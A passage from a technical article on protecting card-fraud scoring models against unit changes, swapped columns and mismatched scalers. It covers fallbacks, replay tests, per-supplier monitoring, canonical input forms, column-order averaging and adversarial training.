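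These were billing errors, not errors by fraud models. No bank or fraud-prevention company appears to have published an account of wrong fraud decisions caused by a unit change, a swapped column or a renumbered category. Companies have little reason to publicise such cases, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how often they happen.

### Columns, scaler and category map

Once a payment passes the contract, the program selects each column by name and puts the values in the order stored with the model. The library's own check of column names can serve as a second safeguard.

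The program then applies the saved scaler, which must come from the same training run as the model. Suppose the old scaler has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 40, and the new one has 55 and 80. A $900 payment becomes 21.25 with the old scaler and 10.56 with the new one. If a team releases the new model but leaves the old scaler in place, the model receives about twice the value it should. The input contract can't detect the error because no unit or column has changed.

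Machine Learning at Scale (2025), a practitioner's newsletter, shows two ways to prevent this. One is to save the scaler and the model in one file. The other, for neural networks, is to save the means, standard deviations and category lists in a separate file. As with the code tables above, the live program has to load the saved category list instead of building a new one.

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents. To confirm that the files belong together, the live program compares the fingerprints of the scaler and category map with those recorded for the model, and does not start if they differ. Abolfadl's system also records the model version, code version and a fingerprint of the feature set with every decision, so an investigator can later find out which versions produced it.

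A release can cause errors even if each version is internally consistent. In July 2025, the fraud-prevention company Sardine gradually rolled out a change to the types of three features. According to Sardine's *Error evaluating rules in /v1/customers API endpoint* (2025), old and new versions of its services handled these features differently and could not read each other's data. Most requests to one service failed for about 30 minutes. It is safer to add a field with the new type and remove the old field only after every service has switched.

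### Deciding a payment that fails the check

The system should raise an error when it finds a mismatch, but the customer at the till still needs an answer. The bank therefore has to decide in advance whether to approve the payment, block it, send it for review, or score it with simpler rules that don't need the faulty field.

There is usually enough time to check inputs before they reach the model. On a laptop processor, Abolfadl's system took 2.7 milliseconds for a typical payment and 8 milliseconds for the slowest 1%, well within its 200-millisecond limit. Fetching the features took most of that time, and comparing a few values with stored limits should take much less.

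Scoring the payment anyway avoids interruptions, but the result can be arbitrary. As in the earlier logistic regression example, a wrong unit can make a model block most payments or approve almost all of them. Either way, the score would look ordinary and the bank would have no record that anything was wrong.

Blocking every payment that fails the check also causes harm. If 2,000 payments fail and 0.17% of them are fraudulent, blocking them all stops about three frauds and refuses almost 2,000 legitimate payments. Approving them all lets the three frauds through, which might cost about $200 if the average fraud is $60. But this estimate assumes that fraudsters don't know about the rule. If they knew that a badly formatted field guaranteed approval, they would send one deliberately.

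Fraudsters might also be able to cause failures on purpose. Sardine's *Elevated latency for customers API* reports that a traffic pattern, "likely fraud attack", strained a database and caused some features to be computed incorrectly, although overall traffic volume was normal. A fallback that approves payments should therefore have low limits on the payment amount and on the number of payments per card.

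The response should also depend on which field is faulty. Almeida considers occasional bad values tolerable, especially in tree models. If account age is missing and the training data included missing ages, the model can score the payment. If the unit of the amount is uncertain, simple rules based on the card's other fields are safer than the model's score, and large or unusual payments can go to review.

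Sardine used a fallback of this kind when a database failed in May 2026. Clients still received rule results based on fewer signals, with a code marking them as incomplete (Sardine, *Increased latency in PROD US for /v1/customers and /v1/issuing/risks endpoints*, 2026). But about 14% of requests to one service returned only an error, so a bank also needs its own fallback for when a vendor returns no usable result.

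The switch to the fallback needs a strict time limit. Sardine's *Elevated latency for EU instance API* (2026) describes requests that waited up to about five seconds for the fallback because one lookup ran past its intended time-out.

A wrongly triggered fallback can do as much damage as a faulty model. Sardine's *Incorrect Very High Risk Evaluations* (2025) describes a timing error that made the system request results before its risk engine had finished. For 48 minutes, the fallback, "default to block", marked legitimate sessions as very high risk. The team should therefore monitor how many payments go to the fallback.

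Someone also has to deal with rejected records. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the British regulator fined Metro Bank £16.7 million over its money-laundering controls. The bank's monitoring system rejected incomplete records and placed them in "Bad Data" folders, but nobody regularly reviewed the rejected account and transaction records. An error in the data feed led to further rejections. Between 2016 and 2020, more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion went unmonitored.

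Metro Bank eventually introduced a daily count that compared the number of records sent with the number received plus the number rejected. A fraud team can make the same check by confirming that the payments the model scored and those the fallback decided add up to all the payments that arrived.

### Replaying known payments

A replay test stores real or invented payments with their expected features, scores and decisions. At every release, the team sends these payments through the complete live path and compares the results with the expected ones. The pre-release relation tests described earlier instead compare two versions of a payment within one system.

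Suppose a supplier sends amounts in cents, and the live system divides them by 100 to convert them to dollars. The model is the earlier logistic regression, with a constant of −5 and weights of 0.01 on the amount in dollars and 0.8 on the night flag. It blocks payments with a fraud probability of at least 0.5. A new release accidentally leaves out the division.

| | Stored record | New release |
|---|---|---|
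| Amount sent | 5716, in cents | 5716, in cents |
| Amount feature | 57.16 | 5716 |
| Night flag | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud probability | 0.026 | Almost 1 |
| Decision | Approve | Block |

One record is enough to stop this release. Storing the features as well as the decision matters because the system would block a $900 payment whether or not the amount was divided by 100. The error would show only in the amount feature, which would be 90,000 instead of 900.

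The stored set should include at least one payment for each supplier, currency and missing-value rule, as well as payments just before and after midnight. Each record also needs the customer's earlier payments, since features such as the 30-day average depend on them.

Small numerical differences between programming languages are normal, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Almeida advises against spending time on differences of a few decimal places. Abolfadl found an exception when converting a boosted-tree model to the ONNX exchange format. The average score changed by only 0.000000074, but 774 of 303,129 decisions changed, raising the number of alerts from 6,458 to 7,232.

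Alerts also rose by 774, so every changed decision was a new alert. Random rounding would normally move some payments across the threshold in each direction. Many payments probably shared a score just below the threshold, which was only 0.000398, and the conversion pushed them over it. A test that allowed an average score difference of 0.000001 would have passed this model. The team should therefore allow small differences in features and scores but require identical decisions, and test many payments near the threshold.

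A replay test can also catch changes outside the team's own code. Recorded Future, which rates online threats such as malicious domains, updated an external library whose change log did not mention an incompatible change. The company's risk rules then produced wrong results, according to its *Disruption to Indicator Risk Scoring*. Replaying stored cases through those rules would probably have exposed the fault before release.

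Retraining the model changes the expected scores but should leave most expected features unchanged, so someone has to review any change to the stored features. If a program automatically replaces the stored values with the new release's output, any error in that output becomes the expected result.

### Monitoring live data

Replay tests use saved inputs, so they can't show that a supplier has changed its data today. To detect such a change, the team has to monitor live payments, tracking each feature's median, the share of missing values and the number of categories that are not in the saved map. A machine-learning course from Google recommends checking training and live data against the same specification, and checking the share of missing values separately because the specification may not cover it.

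Overall figures can hide a problem with one supplier. For example, a bank might process 100,000 payments a day, 2,000 of them from one supplier. Payment amounts follow a log-normal distribution (many small payments and a few large ones), with a median of $40 and a mean of $60. The supplier then starts reporting amounts in cents without telling the bank.

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
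| Median, all payments | $40 | $41 |
| Mean, all payments | $60 | $179 |
| 99th percentile, all payments | $325 | $4,000 |
| Median, this supplier | $40 | $4,000 |

Because 98% of payments are unchanged, the overall median rises only to roughly the old 51st percentile. The supplier's own median rises a hundredfold.

The overall mean and 99th percentile also reveal this error, but not the opposite one. If the bank expects cents and the supplier switches to dollars, the overall mean falls by 2% and the 99th percentile by less than 1%. Both changes could easily pass for normal variation. A model that gives large payments higher scores would also miss frauds after this switch, so separate figures for each supplier matter most here.

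An alert can detect a supplier's switch from dollars to cents within minutes if payments are frequent. Suppose the program raises an alarm when the median of the supplier's latest eleven payments exceeds $400. The sixth payment in cents would normally trigger it, about four minutes after the switch if payments arrive evenly. For a supplier with ten payments a day, it would take more than half a day.

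Keeping separate figures for each supplier also produces more false alarms. With 500 suppliers and fifteen features, the bank makes 7,500 comparisons each time. If each comparison has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the bank will get seven or eight on average. For amounts, the team can reduce false alarms by setting wide limits, which will still catch a hundredfold change.

The same problem affects missing values. If 1% of account ages are normally missing and this supplier stops sending them, the missing share rises to only about 3% overall but to 100% for the supplier. Unseen categories are easier to monitor because there should be almost none, so even a few payments marked "jewelry" instead of "jewellery" stand out.

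Monitoring the model's decisions is another check. The logistic regression that blocks payments above $600 would normally stop about 130 of the 100,000 payments, but after the switch to cents it would stop about 2,100, including 98% of this supplier's payments. Sardine had no alert for such a jump during its 48-minute incident, and a client reported the problem first. The company then planned alerts for sudden increases in very-high-risk sessions at each client.

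### Errors that monitoring misses

Comparing distributions may not reveal that the seven-day and thirty-day average amounts have swapped places. But after the swap, a customer whose seven-day average is $80 and thirty-day average is $50 appears to have reduced their spending instead of increased it.

Almeida's row-by-row comparison would expose the swap if it happened in the live program, because the saved features would differ from the recalculated ones. It would miss the swap if the supplier had made it before sending the columns, because both calculations would start from the same wrong record and agree.

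Correlations between columns may help detect reordering. A customer's one-day average should usually correlate more strongly with the seven-day average than with the thirty-day average, since one day makes up more of a week than of a month. If this pattern suddenly reverses, the columns may have changed places.

Outdated data can also look normal. One of Google's rules is to watch for tables that stop updating without causing an error. The Google Play app store used a table that was six months old, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%. In a fraud model, old terminal fraud shares would still lie between 0 and 1 and have a familiar median, so the team has to monitor separately when the table was last updated.

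Technical success messages are weak evidence that a system is working correctly. Sardine's *Bank account validation failed on certain scenarios* (2025) describes a fault that the company's monitors missed because its data provider kept returning the standard success code. Engineers had also checked for error messages and found none, but a separate fault was deleting some of the logs.

To catch errors in a supplier's data, the bank can arrange a daily test payment with known values. If the seven-day average should be $80 and the thirty-day average $50, the bank can spot a swap as soon as the payment arrives. It can also use the payment to detect a change from dollars to cents, even when the supplier has too few customers for a reliable median.

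## Making the model itself less sensitive

Input checks stop payments that arrive in the wrong format. A team can also make the score depend less on format, either by rewriting each payment just before scoring or by changing how it builds or runs the model. Of the five methods below, some guarantee the same score after a unit change or a column swap, while others only make it more likely. Several discard information that could help detect fraud.

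### Converting every payment to one form

A canonical form is one agreed way of writing down a payment, and the system converts every permitted version to it before scoring. For the hypothetical card issuer, this means converting money to dollars and times to seconds since the start of 1970 UTC, translating merchant codes into one code table, and sorting the columns by name. Write C for this conversion. If C(T(x)) = C(x) for every change T on the list of harmless changes, then

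f(C(T(x))) = f(C(x))

for any model f, because the model receives identical numbers both times. The conversion takes a few multiplications and look-ups per payment. It also loses nothing, since someone with the metadata can reverse every step. If the team adopts the format of the existing training data as its canonical form, it doesn't have to retrain the model.

The guarantee holds only if the metadata are right. If cents arrive labelled as dollars, the program leaves them unchanged.

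Sorting by name can also change the column order. The issuer's five columns in alphabetical order are account_age, amount, average_amount_30d, merchant_type and time. If a supplier renames "amount" to "payment_amount", three of the five change position. Capitalization can also change the order, because many programming languages sort all capitals before lowercase letters. They would put "Time" first, while a database that ignores case would put it last. Translating each supplier's column names into fixed internal names before sorting avoids both problems.

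Even when the column order is fixed, the score also depends on which order was chosen. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, a new column order changed an average of 1.8% of predicted classes in both TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, and 22% for TabPFNv2 on the worst table. Two banks with the same data but different column names could therefore block different payments, although each would treat its own payments consistently. A team could try several orders on validation data and keep the best, but with differences this small, that order may have scored best by chance.

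### Standardising or ranking the values

In live scoring, the effect of standardising depends on where the mean and standard deviation come from. Statistics saved from training, such as the earlier mean of $50 and standard deviation of $40, do not correct an unannounced switch to cents. If the program recalculates them from the latest thousand payments, all in cents, both are also a hundred times larger and the error disappears.

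Recalculated statistics can hide fraud in the same way. For example, a model might flag any payment more than three standard deviations above the mean, a threshold of $170 with the saved statistics. If half of the latest thousand payments are frauds of $900 each, recalculating the statistics from those payments raises the threshold above $900, and the model flags none of the frauds.

| Statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised value of a $900 fraud | Flagged? |
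|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved from training | $50 | $40 | 21.25 | Yes |
| Recalculated during the attack | $475 | $426 | 1.00 | No |

The frauds raise the mean and standard deviation that the model compares them with. In this example, the model misses all of them once they make up about a tenth of recent payments. More data wouldn't solve the problem, because if every amount from a supplier becomes a hundred times larger, no one can tell from the amounts alone whether the unit or the payments changed. It is safer to use recent statistics to raise an alarm and saved statistics to calculate the score.

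Replacing amounts with their ranks has the same weakness if the program ranks payments against recent traffic. During the attack, a $900 fraud would rank only in the top half. Ranks based on saved training data would still place it near the top, but they only limit the effect of a unit error and don't correct it. For amounts with a median of $40 and a mean of $60, distributed as in the earlier monitoring example, a $2 payment sent in cents as 200 would move from the bottom 0.1% to about the 96th percentile.

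Ranking also discards most of the difference between large amounts. On that distribution, payments of $900 and $9,000 both fall in the top 0.03%, so a neural network would receive almost the same number for each. Ranking may harm pretrained models more. In the rank test described earlier, it lowered the accuracy of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 by eight to ten points, though it hardly affected Mitra.

Another option is to clip extreme values, for example by limiting each numeric feature to three standard deviations from its training mean. With the statistics above, a $57.16 payment sent in cents would then count as $170 instead of $5,716, but a real $900 payment would also count as $170. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of robustness tests on four financial datasets, tested this limit against deliberate attacks, not unit errors, and found no reliable benefit. On simulated card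 payments, the attacked network's area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), a measure of alarm quality across thresholds, was 0.326 with clipping and 0.501 without it. The attacks changed each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so clipping had little to remove, and it may have discarded useful information about real but extreme payments.

### Training on many column orders

A team can also shuffle the columns of every training row, so that the model trains on the same values in many orders. Image researchers do something similar when they train on mirrored and rotated pictures.

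Shuffling columns during training only makes sense if each value keeps its name. Suppose a logistic regression has two inputs, the amount and the night flag, and the team shuffles them without names. Each position then holds the amount half the time, so the model learns about the same weight for both positions and can't treat the two features differently. Mixing dollars and cents requires a unit column for the same reason. A tree with that column could learn a cut-off of 220 for dollars and 22,000 for cents, but it would need extra splits for a conversion that dividing by 100 does exactly.

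Training on random column orders doesn't guarantee that a model will handle an order missing from the training data, even if the input includes column names. Thirty columns have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders, and a billion training rows would cover a negligible share of them.

*Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* compares this method with a network that ignores column order by design. The task was to tell real table rows from computer-generated ones, not to detect fraud. Both networks read each row as text. The ordinary one numbers every character by its position in the whole row. The other summarises each column separately, numbering characters only within that column's name and value, then combines the summaries without any position code. Without the numbering within columns, it could not tell "elbow: 201.1" from "below: 1.012", which contain the same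 characters.

The table shows the AUC on test rows from a single retail table, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

| Network | Training order | Test AUC, original order | Test AUC, shuffled columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary | Random | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Invariant | Original | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Training on random orders made the ordinary network less sensitive to column order, but mainly because it became almost useless in every order. The researchers suggest that the network overfitted the column positions, but its AUC was only 0.55 even on shuffled versions of its own training rows. It therefore seems to have hardly learned the task, and a larger network or longer training might have helped.

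The invariant network also did better on tables that neither network had seen in training, with an AUC of 0.69 on shuffled columns against 0.61 for the other network. This comparison may be unfair, because 0.69 matches the paper's result for a version with an extra training step. The version without that step reached 0.67 on the original column order.

### Averaging over column orders

A pretrained network can score the same payment under several column orders and average the results. In the notation used earlier for models that read a labelled table, the average over K orders is

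s_K(x) = (1/K) × [ŷ(P₁x | P₁X, y) + … + ŷ(P_K x | P_K X, y)],

where each P is a random column order that applies to the new payment and to the labelled rows.

Averaging scores over every possible column order would give exact invariance, because shuffling the input would only change the sequence in which the program adds the same scores. With thirty columns, a computer that scored a million orders per second would need more than eight billion billion years. K, the number of orders averaged, is therefore usually small, and some variation remains. If scores have a standard deviation of σ across column orders, the average of K independently chosen orders has a standard deviation of σ/√K, so halving the variation takes four times as many runs.

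For example, suppose a payment's average score over all column orders would be 0.0400. That is just above the lower threshold of 0.0373 in Deng's experiments, so the payment should go to review. Suppose also that σ is 0.005 and the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Orders averaged (K) | Runs per payment | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of approval instead of review |
|---|---|---|---|
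| 1 | 1 | 0.0050 | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0025 | 14% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.0018 | 6% |
| 16 | 16 | 0.0013 | 1.5% |
| 32 | 32 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |

If the full average were exactly 0.0373, the chance would stay at 50% no matter how many orders the team used. Averaging narrows the range of scores in which decisions can flip but doesn't remove it.

Some pretrained models already do this. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) explains that TabPFN averages over column shuffles, and that the n_estimators setting controls how many. *TabPFN-MT* (2026) describes a version that can predict several targets at once. It averages over up to 32 variants of the data that combine rotated columns, rotated class labels and a power transformation. A rotation moves columns from one end of the table to the other without otherwise changing their order, so fifteen columns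 have only fifteen rotations, none of which reverses the table or swaps just two columns.

Averaging can also improve accuracy slightly. Arbel and colleagues report that averaging TabPFN over class orders and random subsets of the rows raised its AUC on 30 tables by 0.0025, to about the level of a single run of their invariant network. Some of that gain may come from varying the rows rather than the class order.

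The main drawback of averaging over column orders is the time it takes. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a single prediction task takes under a second on most benchmark datasets, but a payment system may have only 200 milliseconds. If one run takes 50 milliseconds, only four orders fit into that time unless the bank runs them in parallel on more hardware. The computation for a TabPFN run also grows roughly with the square of the number of labelled rows. For about the same computation, a team could average 32 orders with 1,000 labelled payments, 8 orders with 2,000 or 2 orders with 4,000.

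A fixed random seed can hide the remaining variation. The program then uses the same K shuffles every time, so an identical request gets an identical score, but a request with reordered columns still gets a different one. Sorting the columns by name first removes this difference. Averaging is still useful after sorting because it makes the score depend less on the alphabetical order of the column names.

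A neural network trained on the bank's own data needs a separate copy trained for each column order, because each first-layer weight applies to one column position.

### Building the invariance into the network

The simplest invariant network applies the same function φ to every column and adds up the results:

f(x) = g(φ(n₁, x₁) + φ(n₂, x₂) + … + φ(n_d, x_d)),

where n stands for a column's name, x for its value and g for the rest of the network. Reordering the columns only reorders the terms of the sum, so the score is the same under every order, apart from rounding. One run is enough.

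If φ receives only the values, the network risks the representation collapse described earlier and can't distinguish a customer's seven-day average from the thirty-day one. Passing the column names to φ as well solves this problem, but renaming a column can then change the score.

Mitra avoids both problems by using the labelled rows to tell columns apart. On an artificial table with twelve similar columns, it was 97% accurate, the same as TabPFNv2 with all its position information. But when the Morgan Stanley researchers retrained TabICLv1 from scratch so that neither column order nor class numbering would matter, its accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. They suggest that a network needs to receive the labels early, as Mitra does, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

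Retraining TabICLv1 took 100,000 steps with batches of 512, so most banks would choose a released model instead of building one. They would still have to convert units. A network that is invariant to column order gives the same score whether the amount comes first or last, but if the labelled payments are in dollars, it would treat 5716 cents in a new payment as 5716 dollars.

### Why adversarial training solves another problem

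Adversarial training teaches a model to classify examples correctly after someone has altered them to mislead it. Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all changes δ in a permitted set Δ,

where L is the loss and y the correct label. Fraudsters can benefit from small alterations, as Fok and colleagues showed on the European card data. But this training only prepares the model for the kinds of change in Δ.

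*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to card fraud at Feedzai, a fraud-prevention company. The study used a LightGBM model and about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. In each round, a program took some of the frauds in the training data, searched for changes that lowered their scores, and continued training the model on the altered versions.

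The program changed only things that a fraudster can influence, such as the amount, the time, the location or the card. The penalty was 4 points for faking the location, up to 26 for changing the amount and 49 for switching to a completely different card. After each change, the program updated the features that depended on it. If a card's payments over the last hour totaled $1,200 and the program cut the current one from $100 to $50, the total became $1,150. Changing the total directly could have produced a row that no real sequence of payments could create.

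Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30%. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models still worked. However, they performed 4% to 7% worse than the original on unaltered payments. With the best setting, the loss on the validation data had been only about 1%, so a team should also measure it on later payments.

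The program could multiply an amount by anything from 0.02 to 5. That range excludes a switch from dollars to cents, which multiplies the amount by 100, and the opposite switch, which multiplies it by 0.01. The program also altered only frauds, so the model was never trained to treat a legitimate $9 payment as legitimate when it arrives as 900.

Later results on fraud data are mixed. Zeng and colleagues trained neural networks with and without adversarial examples, then attacked both versions. On three of the four datasets, the attacks could change only features an attacker might control and had to follow rules such as each card having one type.

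| Dataset | PR-AUC under attack, ordinary training | PR-AUC under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| Loan defaults (Lending Club) | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| European card data | 0.598 | 0.580 |

The largest gain was on loan data rather than payment data. The small drop on the European card data means little, because each test set contained only about ten frauds and the results varied widely between the three runs.

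Protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found that training against small calculated changes helped with similar attacks, but much less with coarse corruption that moved values to the lowest or highest in their column. A unit error is more like the coarse corruption. Their results against matching attacks also look too good. The adversarially trained neural network had an AUC of 0.952 to 0.959 on attacked loans, compared with 0.903 for the ordinary network on unaltered ones. The attacks may have left a recognisable pattern that helped the model identify defaults.

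A unit error is also far larger than the changes in these experiments. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled each feature to between 0 and 1 and limited the calculated changes to 0.1. Loan amounts ranged from $500 to $40,000, so a change of 0.1 would equal $3,950, although the main attacks did not change loan amounts. Recording a $14,000 loan in cents would raise its scaled value by about 35, or 350 times the limit.

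The logistic regression from earlier, with a weight of 0.01 per dollar, shows why robustness to small changes is no evidence of robustness to large ones. *FraudBench* limits changes to 0.1 standard deviations, which is $4 when the standard deviation is $40. Adding $4 to the night-time payment of $57.16 raises its fraud probability only from 2.6% to 2.7%, but expressing the original amount in cents raises it to almost 100%.

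Converting units does not help against a fraudster who actually makes a smaller payment. A team facing both problems needs both defences and should test them separately.

### Choosing a method for each kind of model

For every kind of model, the first step is to put the input into canonical form, because this is exact and takes little compute. The choice of further measures depends on how much column order still affects the score and how much time the system has for each payment.

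| Model | Start with | Consider adding | Avoid | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Canonical form | Usually nothing; average several retrained models if retraining flips too many decisions | Shuffled columns without names; ranks recalculated from live payments | Wrong metadata; ties between columns when retraining |
| Neural network trained by the bank | Canonical form and saved scaling statistics | Average of several trained copies; invariant design if columns often change | Statistics recalculated from live payments | Wrong metadata; differences between training runs |
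| Pretrained tabular network | Canonical form for new and labelled payments | Average over as many column orders as time allows, or a column-invariant network such as Mitra | Replacing amounts with ranks, unless tests show no loss | Decisions close to the threshold; numbering of the classes |
| Pretrained language model | One fixed format, with each name beside its value | Average over a few column orders if the cost is acceptable; varied formats during fine-tuning | Changing the wording or format without a new test | Decisions close to the threshold; renamed columns and new units |
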